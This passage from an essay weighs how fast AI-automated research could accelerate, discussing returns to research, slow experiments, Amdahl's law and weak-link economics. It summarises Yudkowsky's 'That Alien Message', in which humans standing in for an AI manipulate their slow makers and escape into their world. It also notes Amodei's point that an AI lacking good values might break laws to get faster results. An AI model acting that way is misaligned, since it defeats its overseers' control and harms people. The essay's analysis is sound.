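Copying a file loses nothing, so in Henrich's model even a single copy would be enough to keep a skill. But human learners in the model sometimes improve a technique by misunderstanding it in a useful way. Exact copies can't improve by accident like this, so any improvement has to come from further training or deliberate research. If AI systems instead pass on their discoveries in writing, readers can misunderstand them, and some of the knowledge can again be lost.

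The written record is also incomplete, because people learn many practical skills by watching and never write them down. The Tongan weavers, for example, had to reconstruct a technique from a museum specimen. Where records are missing, AI systems have to learn from experience, and they are not yet good at it. By one very rough measure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, based on how much computation a human brain does by adulthood.

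### Counting the thinking

The first farms appeared 288,000 years after the first anatomically modern humans. If the population averaged one million over that period, people lived about 290 billion person-years. Kremer's population figures give about twice as many. Ten million AI copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would do 500 million person-years of thinking per year and would need about 580 years to match the smaller total.

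Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider an AI company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI systems. They suggest that after the equivalent of six more years of progress at recent rates, it might have 30 million, which would be far more capable and think 120 times as fast as a person.

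| Population | Person-years of thinking in a year | Years to match the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One million early humans | 1 million | 288,000 |
| 30,000 AI systems at 30 times human speed | 900,000 | 320,000 |
| 10 million AI systems at 50 times human speed | 500 million | about 580 |
| 30 million AI systems at 120 times human speed | 3.6 billion | 80 |
| Eight billion people today | 8 billion | 36 |

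By this count, a company that had just handed all its research to AI systems would need longer than the delay to do as much thinking as humans did during it. But its systems could read about farming, so they wouldn't need 320,000 years to invent it.

The count also treats every year of an early human's life as a year of research. People spent most of those years growing up, finding food and looking after children. If they spent 1% of their time trying out new methods, they put only 2.9 billion person-years into invention, and ten million copies at 50 times human speed could match that in under six years. If they spent 0.1%, the copies would need seven months. Early humans also wasted some effort reinventing things other groups already knew or their own ancestors had forgotten.

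In other ways the count is too favourable to AI. Ten million copies of one model have the same training, so they may have far fewer different ideas than ten million people would. The remaining discoveries are probably harder than the ones early humans made, because people have already found the easy ones. Copies that think 50 times as fast as people would also still have to wait for slow physical processes, such as crops growing.

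We can't correct for all of this precisely, but the 580 years are a poor forecast of how long AI systems would take to become powerful, because early humans spent most of their 290 billion person-years on things that AI systems don't need to do or repeat.

### A gain that happened only once

Pope's argument against a sudden jump in AI also depends on inherited knowledge. He roughly estimates how much humans gained when they began to pass on what they learned. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second as it learns, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as natural selection.

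Pope sees no comparable gain left for AI developers. They train each new model largely from scratch, but with much more computing than the last. Suppose a company trains one model a year and uses 4.5 times as much computing each time, which is about how fast the largest training runs have been growing. All its earlier runs combined would have used only 29% as much computing as the newest one. Reusing all that work would help, but the gain would be nowhere near 100,000-fold.

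A critic could reply that developers still waste a lot of learning after training ends. A company might run millions of copies of a model that solve problems every day without the model improving. If the model could learn from all of them as they worked, every copy would soon know what any one had discovered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar system, which learns from few examples and updates itself while in use, as a discovery AI researchers might one day make. Pope could answer that developers can already collect records of their models' work and train the next model on them, so the benefits would probably arrive gradually.

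Another reply is that even if AI training already includes the step from no culture to some, later steps may still be available. Humans were making stone-tipped weapons more than 279,000 years ago and must have taught one another how, yet they remained foragers for more than a quarter of a million years. How much they gained from passing on knowledge depended on how many people shared it, how well they copied it and whether they could write it down. AI systems may be able to improve on people in each of these respects.

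Pope's reasoning also makes the delay less reassuring. If human abilities took off for reasons that don't apply to AI, the causes of the long delay before that may not apply either. He thinks very fast progress could happen if AI systems did AI research or looked for new training data, though he expects progress by either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

### When research speeds up research

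Unlike early humans, AI systems might be able to design better minds than their own, which could then do more research. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Davidson and Houlden put the two effects into a model of a company where AI systems already do all the research. Its main equation simplifies to:

growth rate of S = c × S^(p − β)

S is the level of AI software, which includes everything that improves AI systems apart from more computing. The amount of computing stays fixed, and c is a constant. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research work, but progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and share the same computers for their experiments. The exponent p accounts for this, so doubling the work multiplies progress by 2^p. The exponent β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Each time S doubles, the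 added difficulty divides progress by 2^β.

If p is larger than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the rising difficulty cancels the extra research, and growth continues at a constant rate. If β is larger, growth slows. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio p/β the returns to research, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

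Suppose p is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a month. The table shows how long it takes to make software a thousand times better, which is about ten doublings, and then a thousand times better again.

| β | r | First thousandfold improvement | Second thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 months | under 4 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 17 months | nearly 4 years |

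Even in the bottom row, where progress is slowing, software improves a thousandfold in less than a year and a half. So a very large change can happen even if new ideas become harder to find and progress stops accelerating.

Nobody knows the value of r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists estimates from several kinds of software. The estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, with training image-recognition systems at about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden adjust such figures for the limited supply of computing and for AI systems becoming cleverer as well as cheaper to run. Their middle estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

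From these estimates, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least for a while, after AI systems took over the research. They also assume that there is a limit to how far software can improve, so r falls as software approaches it. Their simulations give about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

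AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or using robots to build chip factories. Davidson and colleagues think software improvements alone have about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, better chip designs about 65%, and robots that build chip factories about 80%. These estimates leave out laws and other human decisions that might slow progress. The robot-built factories are the closest equivalent to Kremer's loop between population and technology, because they would produce chips to run more AI researchers, without the 20 years it takes a human to grow up.

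These models depend heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computers. Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking always helps to some extent, however few experiments researchers can run. If researchers instead spend most of their time waiting for computers, p is close to zero and the acceleration soon stops. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped the largest training runs. If so, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a company that couldn't add more computers. According to a summary posted under it, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing claims rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain.

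### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough test of whether AI progress could now keep speeding up on its own, without growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's results on many tests into one score.

They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been tripling each year, which implies that 1% more effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. That improvement adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. To keep the acceleration going, this gain must increase research effort by more than 1%, so a full point must increase it by more than about 15%.

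The best available figure is a gain of about 9% in engineers' productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the engineers would have been about nine times as productive.

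Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the real figure below 9%. But that figure is an average over more than a year, and they think each new point now adds more than earlier ones did. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's economists call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

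#### More AI work, but how much more progress?

AI companies use their own systems much more than they did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using AI agents that could write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper as reporting that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. He guesses that the sharp rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

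Spending and lines of code measure how much work AI systems do, not how much faster research is going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers now can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. If writing code and checking it each take half of a project's time, even writing the code instantly would only double the project's speed unless checking also got faster.

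AI systems may be starting to help with the decisions as well. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic has reasons to want a good result for its own product, so the comparison would be more convincing if outsiders had repeated it.

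METR tested AI agents on a real research problem from a public contest, which was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, and that most of that time went on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, $10,000 would have paid people to make training about 4% faster. The test predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, so newer systems might do better.

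People had already found the easy improvements in that contest, which may be why the agents struggled. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have noticed that AI agents can contribute to advanced research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a company could make rapid progress when it first gives its agents a problem, then slow down again. We can't yet tell from a few good months whether progress will keep accelerating.

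The acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems may improve quickly at programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in such abilities is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. AI systems could then become extremely good at improving their own algorithms without their power over the rest of the world growing as much.

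## Whether slow experiments would hold AI back

Slow experiments held back early farmers, and of all the causes of the delay, they are the most likely to hold back AI systems too. Software can check a proof in seconds, but an AI system would still have to wait months for wheat to ripen.

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *Thinkism* that thought can't replace experiments. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems by thinking alone. He imagines that on 12 February 2045 people recognise the first AI system cleverer than a human, and predicts that not much happens the next day. Nobody yet knows enough about cells to cure cancer or stop ageing, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell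 can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to test the simulation against real cells.

Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps a great deal, though not overnight. But he underrates how much people can still learn from existing data. In one scenario he mocks, a new AI system works out how proteins fold. AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. It did so without new experiments, but it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out in laboratories.

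### Power and real-world testing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument beyond science in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that humans get their power more from technology than from intelligence. In a later guide to the essay, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

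Testing is one such limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers of self-driving cars have to put them on real roads to find out how they fail. That takes time, and people may not want to share the road with a car that is still learning. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that, however clever their software was. Ten thousand cars would need less than seven weeks, but somebody would first have to allow them all onto the roads.

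*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that technology came from intelligence. It also objects that slow adoption of AI is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is fair as a point about how capable AI systems are, but slow institutions still matter to how soon AI will have much effect on the world, whatever makes them slow.

#### Amodei's list

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between Kelly's and that of people who expect AI to transform the world within days. Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots does little good without more planes. He then lists five limits that would remain if intelligence were plentiful.

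| Limit | Amodei's example | Could intelligence loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Partly, for example by replacing animal tests with tests on cells |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Yes, by helping to build a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Only slightly |
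| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Partly, by improving how trials work |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, then to matter less as AI systems find ways around most of them. Unlike the other limits, the human constraints are ones people can choose to keep. He assumes that an AI system with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. A system without such values might ignore the human constraints, so people worried about dangerous AI can't rely on them.

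### How much waiting costs

Suppose a research project involves seven years of planning, analysis and other thinking, and three years of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the seven years shrink to less than four weeks. The project still takes a little over three years instead of ten, so it finishes only about 3.3 times as fast.

In general, if a share s of the time goes on waiting and thinking becomes k times as fast, then

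speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about how much adding processors speeds up a computer. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
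| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

In the ten-year project, thinking 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 times would save only another 23 days. This is the strongest argument that returns to intelligence fall off quickly. A mind far beyond ours would finish only slightly sooner than one moderately beyond ours, as long as both had to wait for the same experiments.

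### Ways to shorten the waiting

This calculation treats the three years of waiting as fixed, but a better researcher might not need the same experiments. If AI also cut the waiting to a quarter, the project would take nine months of waiting and less than four weeks of thinking, and would finish about 12 times as fast. Nearly all of the extra gain would come from the shorter wait.

Good planning can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 plant extracts cures a disease in mice, and each test takes a month. Testing the extracts one at a time would take about 42 years on average. A faster method is to mix half of them together, test the mixture, and keep halving whichever group contains the cure, which would take ten tests, or ten months.

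An experimenter could even finish in one month by numbering the extracts in binary, so that each has a ten-digit label of zeros and ones, and making ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every extract with a 1 as its first digit, the second every extract with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. After testing all ten at once, the experimenter can read off the cure's label, which has a 1 for each mixture that works and a 0 for each that fails. Testing all 1,000 extracts separately at the same time would be just as quick, but it would take a hundred times as many mice.

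The mice recover at the same speed in the one-month version as in the 42-year version. But the one-month version fails if the extracts interfere with one another, or if the cure isn't among them. Eighteenth-century doctors could have tested their theories of scurvy much more efficiently and still not had vitamin C on their list.

A fast mind would also have plenty of time to plan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the physical world might seem to slow down tremendously for AI systems near the point of runaway progress. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do more than 11 years' worth of thinking about what to try next during a six-week experiment.

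#### Better drugs need smaller trials

Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a drug's benefit is a tenth as large as the usual spread between patients, it takes about 1,600 patients in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting it. If the benefit is half as large, about 64 are enough. Better drugs would therefore need less testing. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, for example, in nine months.

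Rare side effects are harder to rule out. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If a harm takes ten years to appear, like that of badly prepared manioc, a larger trial won't let researchers observe it directly any sooner.

#### Robots and simulations

In a comment under *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that humanlike robots could make real experiments at least ten times as fast. If the waiting in the ten-year project fell to a tenth, the whole project would go 27 times as fast. But robots can only speed up the handling of samples, not the growth of cells. If half the waiting is for growth, the project would go a little under six times as fast. Another commenter there doubts that anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's limits are unavoidable. That is a reasonable argument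 for being unsure about the limits, but not for expecting them to disappear.

Simulation helps most where scientists already know the rules. Engineers can simulate thousands of car crashes because they understand well how steel behaves. Kelly is right that somebody has to check each new simulation against reality, but they can then reuse it as often as they like. Chaotic systems remain hard to predict even with a perfect simulation. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times as precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

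#### A faster project or more projects

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make biology progress about ten times as fast, so 50 to 100 years of discoveries would take five to ten. By the speed-up formula, thinking 100 times as fast speeds up a project tenfold only if waiting takes up at most 9% of its original time. That share seems low for a field in which animal experiments can take months and human trials years. His forecast therefore depends on shortening the waits or running many more projects at once.

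More projects can raise the number of discoveries a year without making any one of them arrive sooner. If a treatment needs four six-month rounds of experiments, each building on the last, it will take at least two years, but a thousand laboratories could develop a thousand different treatments in that time. This explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average pace could be the same. A single year leaves too little time for repeated attempts.

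His main evidence that cleverer researchers would help is that a few discoveries have driven most of the progress in biology, and that the same people often made several of them. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a shortage of thought sometimes held biology back, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of a great many bacterial oddities, and it was harder to tell which were worth pursuing.

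### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from the data it already has. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so the flickers form a stream of binary digits, or bits.

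People soon notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the one before it, and that after 16,384 bits the whole pattern starts to repeat with small changes, like the rows of a picture. The message stops after about six weeks and 4.2 million bits. After years of study, two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a space with five dimensions. To avoid fooling themselves, researchers give bright students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the rest. Ten years later a second grid arrives and fits the five-dimensional theory. People eventually work out much of the physics of the senders' world from a handful of frames.

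The senders are slow, rather stupid beings who are running the human world as a simulation. Humans read their physics papers, trick one of them into mixing some vials, and build tiny machines in the senders' world. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders. In Yudkowsky's analogy, humanity is an AI system and the senders are its makers. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

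He accepts that there are limits. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, which is why the search through the plant extracts needs ten yes-or-no results. Repeated information adds nothing, and a bit unrelated to a fact can't help anyone learn it. But he thinks people fall far short of these limits. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could carry out. It considers every theory a computer could run, prefers simple ones and updates them all with each observation.

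#### What a webcam can't see

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal counters that a falling apple contains too little information about gravity. Under Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In ten seconds, that attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, roughly ten times the width of an atom. (titotal's own figure for the distance is about ten times smaller because of a slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A webcam would show two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction, so the obvious theory would be that objects don't attract each other at all.

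To measure the gravitational force between objects, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus in the eighteenth century with heavy balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. Nobody could have made that measurement by accident. More frames of the apple add little, because after the first few they mostly repeat what the viewer already knows. titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's laws, so a mind that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

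Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a possibility, but titotal has still shown that a list of possible theories is of little use until some observation can distinguish between them. Both sides agree that people could learn more from their data than they do, and titotal adds that a real AI system would have far more data than three frames. It could start with the results of every published experiment.

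The story also gives its heroes half a billion years of thought in three days, which makes them about 60 billion times as fast as the senders. Amodei assumes AI systems would think at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, an AI system would get about ten months of thought in three days.

Even Yudkowsky's humans need the senders' laboratories to make their first machines, and those machines work at the first attempt. Amodei thinks getting things to work the first time is the hard part of going very fast. If a design has ten parts and each has a 90% chance of working the first time, the whole has a 35% chance. Raising each part's chance to 99% raises the whole to 90%, so better thinking could save many repeated trials. But the thinking would have to be very good, and even at 99% per part, a design with a hundred parts would fail more often than not.

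### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the argument, in which any scarce task can limit output, not only experiments. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They start from the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and Σ means adding up over all the tasks. The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is ½, for example, the formula becomes

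Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each done at a level of 1, so that output is 1/10. If AI makes the level of one task unlimited, that task's term in the denominator drops to zero, and output rises only to 1/9. Automating five tasks doubles the original output. Automating four more raises it another fivefold, to 1, where the one remaining task limits it. Most of the gain comes near the end. This is the speed-up formula with tasks in place of years.

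Using the full model, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. Machines improve much faster than people do, so an economy gains by handing them more of its tasks. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, much as population does in Kremer's model.

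These figures are preliminary, and one important input is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. The forecasts also depend on how soon machines take over the last few tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also predicts modest effects at first, as Jones does. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

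Computers provide some evidence that weak links limit productivity. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. But these computers could do only a few kinds of task. An AI system that could also decide what to calculate would remove that particular weak link.

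Slow experiments are a harder limit to remove than most of those in this model. The model's weak links are tasks that people do and that robots might one day do instead, but a growing season isn't a task that a machine can take over.

Weak links also slow down benefits more than they prevent harm. Jones warns that breaking one link can break a whole chain, so someone could do great damage with an AI system that was superhuman only at programming, for example by hacking the financial system. Curing a disease, by contrast, requires every step to work. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to expect a long wait for new medicines than for dangerous AI.

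### Mathematics, software and medicine

The wait for experiments is much longer in some fields than in others. In *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey argues that people who expect very fast progress are probably right about mathematics and computer science, where software can check an answer at once, but that most other knowledge has to wait for a test in the real world.

#### Mathematics

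AI systems have begun to settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how points, lines and other shapes can be arranged.

Mathematical proofs don't require experiments, so faster thinking leads almost directly to more proofs. The remaining delay is the time people take to check them. If an AI system wrote 500 proofs in a day and a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one person about 19 years, or a hundred people ten weeks. Writing the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, can make checking much faster. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians care about, and decide whether it was worth proving.

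#### Software

Programmers can also test their work quickly, but a finished product needs more than a good model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the systems that choose what people see on social media, which use machine-learning models but also need other software. That software can run to about a million lines, and people had to write it by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI systems now write much of that kind of code too, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

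Even so, writing code is only part of the work, so software development can have a large bottleneck though it involves almost no waiting on natural processes. If coding takes up 40% of the time behind a new release, then by the speed-up formula, coding three times as fast would make the whole release only about 1.4 times as fast, and coding instantly would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. People have to review code, agree on what to build and find customers. AI may learn to do more of this, so these steps could become less of a bottleneck. Finding customers may be the hardest part to speed up, because making apps easier to write doesn't make more people want another one.

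#### Medicine

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that getting from the choice of protein to a drug candidate took about 18 months. Tests in people began within about a year after that.

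The first results on whether the drug helps patients came out in June 2025, more than four years after Insilico had its candidate. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues describe a trial of 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and with groups this small, the difference could be partly luck.

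Getting from the choice of protein to those results took about six years. If AI had eliminated the first 18 months, the process would still have taken four and a half years, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But each patient took the drug for just 12 weeks. Most of the other four years went on safety tests, permissions, finding patients and analysing results. Better organisation could speed up much of this work, as it did for the COVID-19 vaccines.

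The next stage is harder to shorten. Large trials of earlier drugs for this disease treated patients for 52 weeks, because the lungs get worse slowly and a short trial can miss a drug's effect. A cleverer researcher might find a change in the blood after a month that reliably predicts the state of the lungs after a year. Researchers would still have to follow some patients for the full year to check the prediction, but they could then test many other drugs in a month each.
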